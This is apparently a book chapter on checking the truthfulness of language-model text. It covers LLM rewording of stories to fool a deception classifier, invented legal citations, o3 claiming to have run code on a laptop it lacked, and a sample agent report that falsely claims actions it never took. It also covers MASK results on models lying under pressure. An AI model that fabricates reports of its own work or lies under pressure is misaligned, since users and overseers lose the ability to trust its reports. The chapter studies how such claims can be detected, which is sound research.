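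Comparing a model's honest and dishonest statements would avoid confusing authorship with truth, because the same model writes both. Few studies seem to have scored such statements on content cues. In a small test of this kind, Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis asked two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and a version of Llama, for truthful and deceptive reviews of places to visit. The models wrote as American citizens in English and as Mexican citizens in Spanish, producing about 30 reviews per model and language.

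| Cue | Pattern in the models' reviews | Earlier findings for people |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | More in deceptive reviews, except from Llama in English | The same, across cultures |
| Hedges | Associated with deception | The same |
| Positive emotion | Associated with truth in both models and languages | Emotion matters only in deceptive texts |
| Negative emotion | Associated with deception in both models and languages | Not linked to truth and deception in this opposed way |
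| Cultural differences in deception | Not reproduced | Present |

Cultural differences in deception are a demanding test of whether a model has learned how people lie. In research that Velutharambath and colleagues review, liars used "I" less than truth tellers in individualistic cultures but more in collectivistic ones. A model that had learned only a general idea of deceptive writing would not reproduce this reversal.

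Neither model had visited the places it reviewed, so the "truthful" reviews were as invented as the deceptive ones. The test therefore shows how an instruction changed the wording. The link between negative emotion and deception may reflect a stereotype about liars, or the models may have treated a deceptive review as an unfair complaint. The differences between truthful and deceptive reviews also varied between the two models, so an assessor could not apply a rule learned from one to the other.

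Papantoniou and colleagues did not compare accounts that followed known facts with ones that contradicted them, and the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues measured false claims, not content cues. It is therefore still largely unknown whether a model's own lies contain fewer of the details that human lies lack.

### How stable the human cues are

Comparing models with people assumes that people show a stable pattern for models to copy. Velutharambath and colleagues provide a test of this assumption with German and English arguments that they collected and labelled by whether the writer believed the claim.

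In the first collection, of 1,031 German texts, people stated their belief only after writing. Arguing for a claim can change what someone thinks of it, so in the next two collections, of 968 German and 804 English texts, participants first chose a claim they strongly believed and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite claim.

In all three collections, deception had no significant correlation with cues such as word count, sentence complexity, emotion, hedging, self-reference, and words for perception, time and space. Programs that classified the texts performed near chance, although some did well on older collections of lies.

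Correlations across these and four older English collections ranged from about −0.2 to 0.3. With equal numbers of true and deceptive texts, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an effect size of about 0.63, so the strongest cues were not negligible. But the direction of a cue could change, as when a computer score for "authentic" language was associated with truth in arguments about abortion or the death penalty and with deception in people's descriptions of their plans for the week.

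Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier success came from how researchers had collected the texts. That plausibly explains why cues change direction, but the new collections are also a hard test because the writers had no event to remember and little to lose.

Some participants also appeared to have used text-generation tools, judging by how quickly they wrote and how they formatted their answers. The researchers removed the cases they could identify but acknowledge that others may remain. Any researcher who collects human lies online now has to consider that a model may have written some of them.

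### Stories reworded by a model

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, examined human accounts before and after rewriting. The stories came from Hippocorpus, a collection that Maarten Sap and colleagues published in 2020 and Kleinberg and colleagues also used to test ratings of detail. Some writers described an event they remembered, while others imagined one from a summary of two or three sentences.

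Pfründer and colleagues call the imagined stories deceptive, but the people who wrote them were following the researchers' instructions, with no reason to fear exposure and nobody to persuade. Hippocorpus is therefore well suited to studying whether a writer experienced an event, but not how liars protect themselves, such as whether they avoid checkable details.

The researchers trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of story. It correctly classified 78 per cent of 505 stories it had not seen. They then selected 262 stories that it had classified correctly with at least 80 per cent confidence, and asked people and a language model, Llama 3.3, to reword them so that the classification changed. Both had to keep the meaning and received the classifier's result after each of up to ten attempts. After exclusions, the analysis covered 223 sets of attempts by people and 278 by the model.

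The researchers also asked Llama 3.3 simply to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning truth or deception.

| Who reworded the stories, and how | Imagined stories the classifier then accepted as true | True stories it then called deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| People, trying to change the verdict, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3, trying to change the verdict, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
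| Llama 3.3, trying to change the verdict, first attempt | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3, plain paraphrase, one attempt | 35.4% | 0.8% |

People could change the classifier's verdict in either direction about half of the time. Llama 3.3 was much better at making imagined stories look true but almost never made a true story look false. The other two models tested, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, also shifted the classifier's confidence more for imagined stories than for true ones, though the difference was smaller for Qwen 3.

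The plain paraphrase matters most in everyday use, because people often ask a model to tidy their writing without meaning to deceive anyone. It led the classifier to accept as true more than a third of the imagined stories it had confidently identified as imagined. The researchers had selected stories with extreme scores, which tend to be more moderate when measured again, so some loss of confidence was likely anyway. But selection alone is unlikely to explain the result, because they selected the true stories in the same way, and the classifier's confidence in those fell by only about one percentage point, compared with 32 for the imagined ones.

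Pfründer and colleagues compare the classifier's AUC of 0.86 on all 505 test stories with its AUC of 0.77 on selected stories that the model had rewritten to try to change the verdict. This comparison understates the loss, because the classifier had ranked every selected true story above every selected imagined one, so the AUC for those stories was 1 before rewriting.

The 0.77 also means that imagined stories still tended to score lower than true ones after the model rewrote them, even though most scored on the "true" side of the cut-off. Someone who knew that a model had reworded every story could raise the cut-off and recover part of the lost accuracy, but an assessor judging a single statement rarely knows whether a model reworded it.

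### What the rewriting changed

A computer calculated a reality monitoring (RM) score for each version by adding the percentages of words for perception, for place, time and movement, and for emotion, then subtracting the percentage of words for thinking. The table shows average changes from the original story. The third row is the sum of the first two, which is the change in the score that did not come from words for thinking.

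| Measure | People, aiming to sound true | People, aiming to sound false | Llama 3.3, aiming to sound true | Llama 3.3, aiming to sound false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM score | +0.81 | −2.96 | +2.26 | +2.57 |
| Words for thinking | −0.91 | +1.93 | −1.36 | −2.32 |
| Words for perception, context and emotion | −0.10 | −1.03 | +0.90 | +0.25 |
| School grade needed to read the text | +4.0 | +2.0 | +7.1 | +9.0 |
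| Number of sentences | −3.6 | −0.8 | −4.9 | −3.6 |

People raised the reality monitoring (RM) score when they wanted a story to sound true and lowered it when they wanted it to sound false, as the theory predicts. The model raised the score in both cases, so the score could not be used to tell whether the model had been asked to make the story sound true or false.

Llama 3.3 raised the score mostly by removing words for thinking, not by adding much sensory detail. The removals accounted for about 90 per cent of the rise when it tried to make true stories sound false, and about 60 per cent when it tried to make imagined stories sound true. People who made stories sound true did not, on balance, add words for perception, context and emotion. A human coder who counted sights and sounds might therefore have seen less change than the computer score showed.

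Words for thinking were also among the few cues to lying in Loconte and Kleinberg's study of people who mixed lies into true accounts. The lies contained more language about cognition and memory, and the truthful versions contained more about other people, but the differences were often small. A model that removes words for thinking can erase one of these weak cues whether or not the story is true.

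Pfründer and colleagues suggest that the model lacks an adequate statistical picture of deceptive writing, perhaps because its developers trained it to be helpful and honest. Papantoniou and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, since their models did write differently when told to deceive. But the tasks also differed, since a model inventing a review can add complaints and hedges freely, while one rewording a story has to keep its content. Training for honesty may have nothing to do with the different results, and Pfründer and colleagues did not test models without it.

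The people may have had an advantage in learning how to change the classifier's verdict, because they saw it after every attempt. The model received the same feedback, but only with zero-shot prompts, which contained no worked examples of successful rewriting. With examples, it might have learned to make true stories sound false.

Some details changed even though the rewritten stories were required to keep the meaning. One of the imagined stories describes breakfast with a niece whom the narrator picked up at about nine. A person's version kept the time, but the model's version left it out and added a remark about creating lasting memories. Independent raters thought the model's versions followed from the original summaries as well as the original stories did, but comparing a story with a summary of a few sentences would seldom reveal a lost time or an added feeling.

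### How far the result applies

The study depends on one classifier, which had learned many patterns specific to Hippocorpus. It did little better than guessing when the researchers tried it on other collections.

| Collection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hippocorpus stories not used in training | 78% |
| Hotel reviews | 57% |
| Opinions on controversial topics | 51% |
| Plans for the coming week | 56% |
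| Statements from real trials | 59% |

The model's rewriting may therefore have made imagined stories more like the remembered stories in Hippocorpus, but no more like true accounts in general. Pfründer and colleagues acknowledge that people, too, may have succeeded by finding weaknesses in this program rather than by understanding real cues to deception.

Most of the detailed analysis covers a single model, Llama 3.3, and other models might change different cues. The researchers also cut the stories to about 500 characters, or roughly 100 words. In a long witness statement, a model has more to alter, but an assessor also has more to compare.

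Kleinberg and colleagues found that rewriting aimed at a particular judge, whether human or computer, can reduce detection to chance.

### A true statement polished by a model

The cyclist from Harbour Road might ask a model to improve her written statement before she sends it to the insurer, perhaps because English is her second language. The classifier classified 99.2 per cent of the paraphrased true stories as true, but it had confidently classified all of them as true before the paraphrase. Among all the test stories, it had wrongly classified 27 per cent of the true ones as deceptive, and the experiment does not show whether paraphrasing would have helped their writers.

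A verdict of "true" would also help her less. In the selected stories, such a verdict had a likelihood ratio of 0.992/0.354, or about 2.8, after paraphrasing, and 0.958/0.906, or about 1.06, after the model's repeated attempts to change the verdict. An insurer who knows claimants can have their statements reworded should therefore give less weight to a favourable verdict, including one on an honest claim. These ratios cannot be used for a real claim because they apply only to stories the classifier had found easy. They do show how other people's use of a model can weaken an honest person's evidence.

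A human assessor would face different problems. Pfründer and colleagues did not score the stories with criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), but ordinary polishing would probably affect the scores in some predictable ways.

| What the cyclist wrote | What a polished version might say | Effect on the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "The van behind me hooted. No, the hooting was afterwards." | "After the collision, the driver sounded his horn." | The correction disappears, and the text now gives an order of events that she left unclear |
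| "I don't remember what colour the van was." | Nothing | An admitted gap in memory disappears |
| "My oranges had rolled across the road." | "My oranges scattered across the cold, wet road." | The sensory score rises because of details she did not supply |
| "I hadn't got my lights on, so it's partly my fault." | "Visibility was limited." | An admission of fault disappears, and the insurer loses a relevant fact |

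The polished version might score higher on RM and lower on CBCA, although the cyclist's memory is the same. The detail the model invented about the road surface could harm her more than a low score. She had said that the sun was in the driver's eyes, and a weather record might confirm that the road was dry. The insurer would then have caught her in a false statement, although she had told the truth in her own draft and had not noticed the change.

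Polishing can also create contradictions between successive accounts, which matter in statement validity assessment (SVA). If the cyclist later describes the accident aloud, she will probably leave out the wet road and may mention her missing lights. The assessor may suspect that she has changed her story, when the accounts differ because a model edited one of them.

An assessor who has only the polished version cannot tell whether corrections and doubts were removed from the cyclist's account or were never there. The assessor could find out from her first draft, or from a recording of an interview in which she tells the story in her own words.

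## Checking a model's account against records

An assessor can check the claims in a text even without a first draft or an interview. If a shop's till recorded the sale of a lamp at twenty past six, the sale took place, whether an honest customer, a burglar or a language model wrote the sentence about it. The verifiability approach (VA) counts a detail that merely looks checkable as a sign of truthfulness because liars fear exposure, but a model may have no equivalent of that fear.

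### Invented court decisions

A legal citation is among the easiest details to check, because it names the parties, the court and the year, and gives the volume and page where a reader can find the decision. A lawyer who made one up would risk his career, and his opponent could discover it in minutes, so people rarely have a reason to invent one.

In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research in a passenger's claim against the airline Avianca. The brief cited several decisions that did not exist, and when the court asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers supplied excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), compared one of these decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with court records.

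| Detail in the invented decision | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| A party named Varghese | The appeals court's clerk found no such party since electronic filing began in 2010 |
| Docket number 18-13694 | The number belongs to another case, *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Volume 925, page 1339 of the *Federal Reporter* | The citation leads to another case, *J.D. v. Azar* |
| Judges Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | All three are real, but Higginbotham belongs to a different appeals court |
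| Quotations from earlier decisions | Several of the earlier decisions do not exist either |

A VA coder would have credited nearly all of these details. The judges' names are the least useful of them for refuting the decision. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, notes that Higginbotham sometimes sits on the other court as a visiting judge, so his presence on the panel was unusual but possible. The text also had internal faults. It began with a widow's claim over a man's death and continued with a different man whom an airline had refused to let board, so it would have failed the logical structure criterion of criteria-based content analysis (CBCA).

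Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He testified that he thought ChatGPT must have found the case somewhere, perhaps among unpublished decisions, and never imagined that it could be made up. That inference works fairly well with people, who seldom invent docket numbers. Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty for the brief they had filed, but the program that produced the citation faced no penalty.

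Developers could discourage models from inventing citations by penalising it during training. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and had reached 117 in the fourth by then. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools.

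The fall may be smaller than it looks. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older cases since then. The counts for recent quarters may therefore still rise. The database also omits any fabrication that no court noticed.

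Inventions have also become harder to notice. In *Fletcher*, a lawyer filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, nearly all attached to real cases. The lawyer claimed, for example, that a court had reversed a penalty it had actually upheld. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports a company's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent were misdescriptions of real ones and 20 per cent were false quotations. Someone who checks only whether a case exists would miss almost half of these errors. The checker also has to find the quoted words in the decision and read enough of it to see whether it supports the point.

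An assessor also needs to check that a witness exists before judging the witness's statement. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order contained an invented decision and declarations from people who did not exist. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. Scoring those declarations for sensory detail might not have revealed that the witnesses were invented.

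### A computer that the model did not have

A model can also report actions it never took. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had repeatedly claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and to have copied the numbers into its answer.

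This claim contains about four details: running the code, the laptop, the place outside ChatGPT, and the copying that followed. On the four-category list for reality monitoring (RM), it would score one point for place, one for the order of events, and none for sights or sounds. The year 2021 would not add a point, because it dates the laptop, not the calculation. A VA coder could count the first three details as checkable, because a computer stores files and a history of commands. The share of checkable details would then be 0.75, compared with 0.33 for the alibi about the lamp.

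If a person claimed to have run code on a laptop, an investigator would ask to see the laptop. To check the same claim from a model, she needs the list of tools it could use in that conversation and the software's log of each call. This version had no code tool and no laptop, so it could not have run the code. The numbers in its answer could still be right, but she would have to repeat the calculation to find out.

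She has to check the records of the particular conversation, because the same words may be true in another one. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini lists the programming language Python among the released models' tools, so "I ran the code" could be an accurate report from the released o3, although the part about the MacBook would still be false.

### Splitting an account into claims

The same check works for a longer account if the assessor takes it one claim at a time:

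1. Split the account into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
2. Sort them into claims about the world, claims about the model's own actions, and claims to experiences it cannot have had.
3. Check the claims about the world against independent sources, and those about the model's actions against the tool log.
4. Record the shares of claims that the evidence confirms, refutes or leaves open.

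Suppose an agent sends its user this report:

> I opened the websites of six guesthouses in Aldham and phoned two of them. The Old Mill has eleven rooms and is 400 metres from the station. It serves breakfast until ten. The owner is Greta Lind, who speaks Danish. I booked a double room there for 12 May and saved the confirmation in your travel folder. I loved the smell of bread in the hallway.

| Claim | About | Evidence | Result |
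|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened six guesthouses' websites | Own action | The log lists two | Refuted |
| 2. Phoned two guesthouses | Own action | The agent had no telephone tool | Refuted |
| 3. The Old Mill has eleven rooms | World | The licensing register lists eleven | Confirmed |
| 4. It is 400 metres from the station | World | A map gives 1.4 kilometres | Refuted |
| 5. Breakfast runs until ten | World | The guesthouse confirms it | Confirmed |
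| 6. Greta Lind owns it | World | The business register names her | Confirmed |
| 7. She speaks Danish | World | No source found | Uncheckable so far |
| 8. Booked a double room for 12 May | Own action | The booking service returned a confirmation | Confirmed |
| 9. Saved the confirmation | Own action | The log shows an error | Refuted |
| 10. Loved the smell of bread | Experience | The agent has no means of smelling | Refuted |

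The evidence confirms 40 per cent of the claims, refutes 50 per cent and leaves 10 per cent open. Three of the five claims about the world are correct, but only one of the four about the agent's own work is, and this difference matters to the user.

The shares also depend on how the assessor splits the text into claims. If she counts the date of the booking separately from the room, the confirmed share rises to 5 out of 11, or 45 per cent. The claims also differ in importance. A missing copy of the confirmation is a minor problem for the user, but if the claim to have made the booking had been false, he would have had no room. The assessor should therefore report the table along with the totals, so that readers can see which claims failed.

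The claim about Danish should remain open, even though the claim about the owner was correct. A witness who is right about several things probably knew the place, which makes her other claims more believable. But an agent may have copied the owner's name from a web page and made up the claim about Danish in the same sentence. Because an agent's claims can have different origins, confirming one supports the others less than it would for a witness.

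A missing log entry refutes a claim only if the software records every call. Some actions leave no entry, so the tool log could not confirm or refute a claim that the agent weighed the price against the distance. A success message shows only what a service returned. The guesthouse may have given the room to someone else, which a telephone call would reveal.

### Measuring false reports of finished work

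The rate at which agents falsely report finished work depends on the denominator. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 80, and reports those 80 and five of the 20 failures as finished. It makes false reports on 5 per cent of all tasks and 25 per cent of failed tasks, and about 6 per cent of its 85 reports of success are false. A user who has just received a report of success needs the last figure. The 25 per cent is a better measure of how the agent behaves when it fails, because a more capable agent could lower the other two figures by failing less often.

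### Letting a program do the checking

Checking by hand is practical for ten claims but not for every claim in a thousand reports. In most programs for automatic checking, a language model splits the text into claims, a search engine looks for sources, and a model judges whether the sources support each claim.

Jerry Wei and colleagues tested a program of this kind in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The program agreed with human checkers on 72 per cent of about 16,000 claims. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged the program right in 76. If those 100 were typical, the program was wrong on about 7 per cent of all claims, plus any on which it and the human checkers made the same mistake. Newer models may do better.

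Even a small error rate matters when most claims are true. Suppose a report contains 90 true claims and 10 false ones, and a program misjudges one in ten of each. It will reject nine of the false claims and nine of the true ones, so half of its rejections will be wrong. A person should check the rejected claims before anyone accuses the author of an error.

A model with access to a good database can still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. The tools were answering legal questions rather than checking claims, but a checker that uses a model to read retrieved documents could misread a decision in the same way.

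Checking whether a case exists is simpler, since a program only has to match the citation to a court's records. Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker, and Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes the free tools of the Free Law Project, an American non-profit organisation. A citation checker will not find bad arguments, though, and Hicks warns that a model's mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that quietly harm the client.

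A program that checks facts should not also judge whether the author was lying. Velutharambath and colleagues examined language models' explanations for their verdicts on deception and found that the models treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty. A model that does this would label an honest mistake a lie and fail to flag a true statement that its author did not believe.

### Asking separately what the model believes

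A refuted claim is false but not necessarily dishonest, because dishonesty depends on what its author believed. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to establish what a model believes by asking it about the same fact twice, once under pressure to misstate it and once without.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition whose truth is known, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). A pressure prompt gives the model a task in which a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a press statement. In separate prompts, the researchers ask three neutral questions about the proposition, plus two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. If the answers to the neutral questions conflict, the researchers record the model as having no belief. Another language model works out which answer each response gives,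 and a program compares the answers.

| Neutral answers: was the rate above 5 per cent? | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Honest and accurate |
| Yes | No | Lie |
| No | No | Honest but inaccurate |
| No | Yes | Lie, although the statement is true |
| They conflict | No | No belief, so not a lie |
| Yes | Avoids the question | Evasion, so not a lie |

Fact-checking alone would put the second and third rows together, because both statements are false. It would also pass the fourth.

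Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. The table gives the share of examples in which some of them lied by this definition.

| Model | Lies |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

No leading model in the main comparison answered honestly in more than 46 per cent of examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have evaded the question or shown no consistent belief in at least 27 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

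These rates come from tests of early 2025 models with prompts that people wrote to produce lies, so they do not show how often a current model lies in ordinary use. Later results vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of about 45 per cent for a coding model and 88.3 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. These scores are shares of honest answers, so they are comparable to the earlier 46 per cent, but not to the 73 per cent of examples in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided lying. None of these scores measures false reports of finished work, because MASK compares a model's answers with each other and not with a log.

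Researchers can also raise the score without teaching the model new facts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adjusting the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B while it wrote raised its share of honest answers from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. This suggests that many of its false answers did not come from missing information. Anthropic tested several ways of making models state what they believe, and found that prompts that encourage honesty and further training on examples that discourage deception in general worked best.

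### Is the elicited belief a belief?

The neutral answer is also text the model wrote. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether models have beliefs, and define a belief as an answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Repeating the question tests whether the answer is stable, but a practised human liar also gives stable answers. If a model gave the same false answer in every setting, MASK would record it as an honest mistake.

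Ren and colleagues also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This makes the labels less likely to be arbitrary, but the replies are still only the model's answers. Examples in which the prompt gives the model the facts avoid this problem best. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these need no separate question about belief, because the facts are already in the text the model received. A researcher can compare the statement with that text, as she would with an agent's log, though she still has to assume that the model used it.

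MASK also assumes that the model intends to deceive. The definition of lying that Ren and colleagues adopt requires the speaker to want the listener to believe the false statement, but they built this intention into the situations and did not test for it in each response. A model that drafts a misleading press statement on request may be following an instruction, much as a copywriter does, and people disagree about whether the copywriter is lying. The result is still useful for finding out whether a model will produce such a statement.

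The labels are less reliable for a single response than for comparing models. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4 per cent of cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that MASK checks only one proposition in each response. In one example, the model did not lie about whether church staff knew of rodents in the building, so MASK did not count a lie, even though the model had made up other details, including that the church was working with a pest control company. According to the paper, this is less serious when researchers only want to know which of two models lies more often.

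An assessor could apply the same method to o3's claim about the MacBook. In new conversations with the same tools, she would ask the model several times whether it can run code or use a computer outside the chat, without mentioning the calculation. If it consistently answered no, the claim would contradict those answers and count as a lie under MASK. If it consistently answered yes, the claim would still be false, but she would have no evidence that it contradicted what the model believed.
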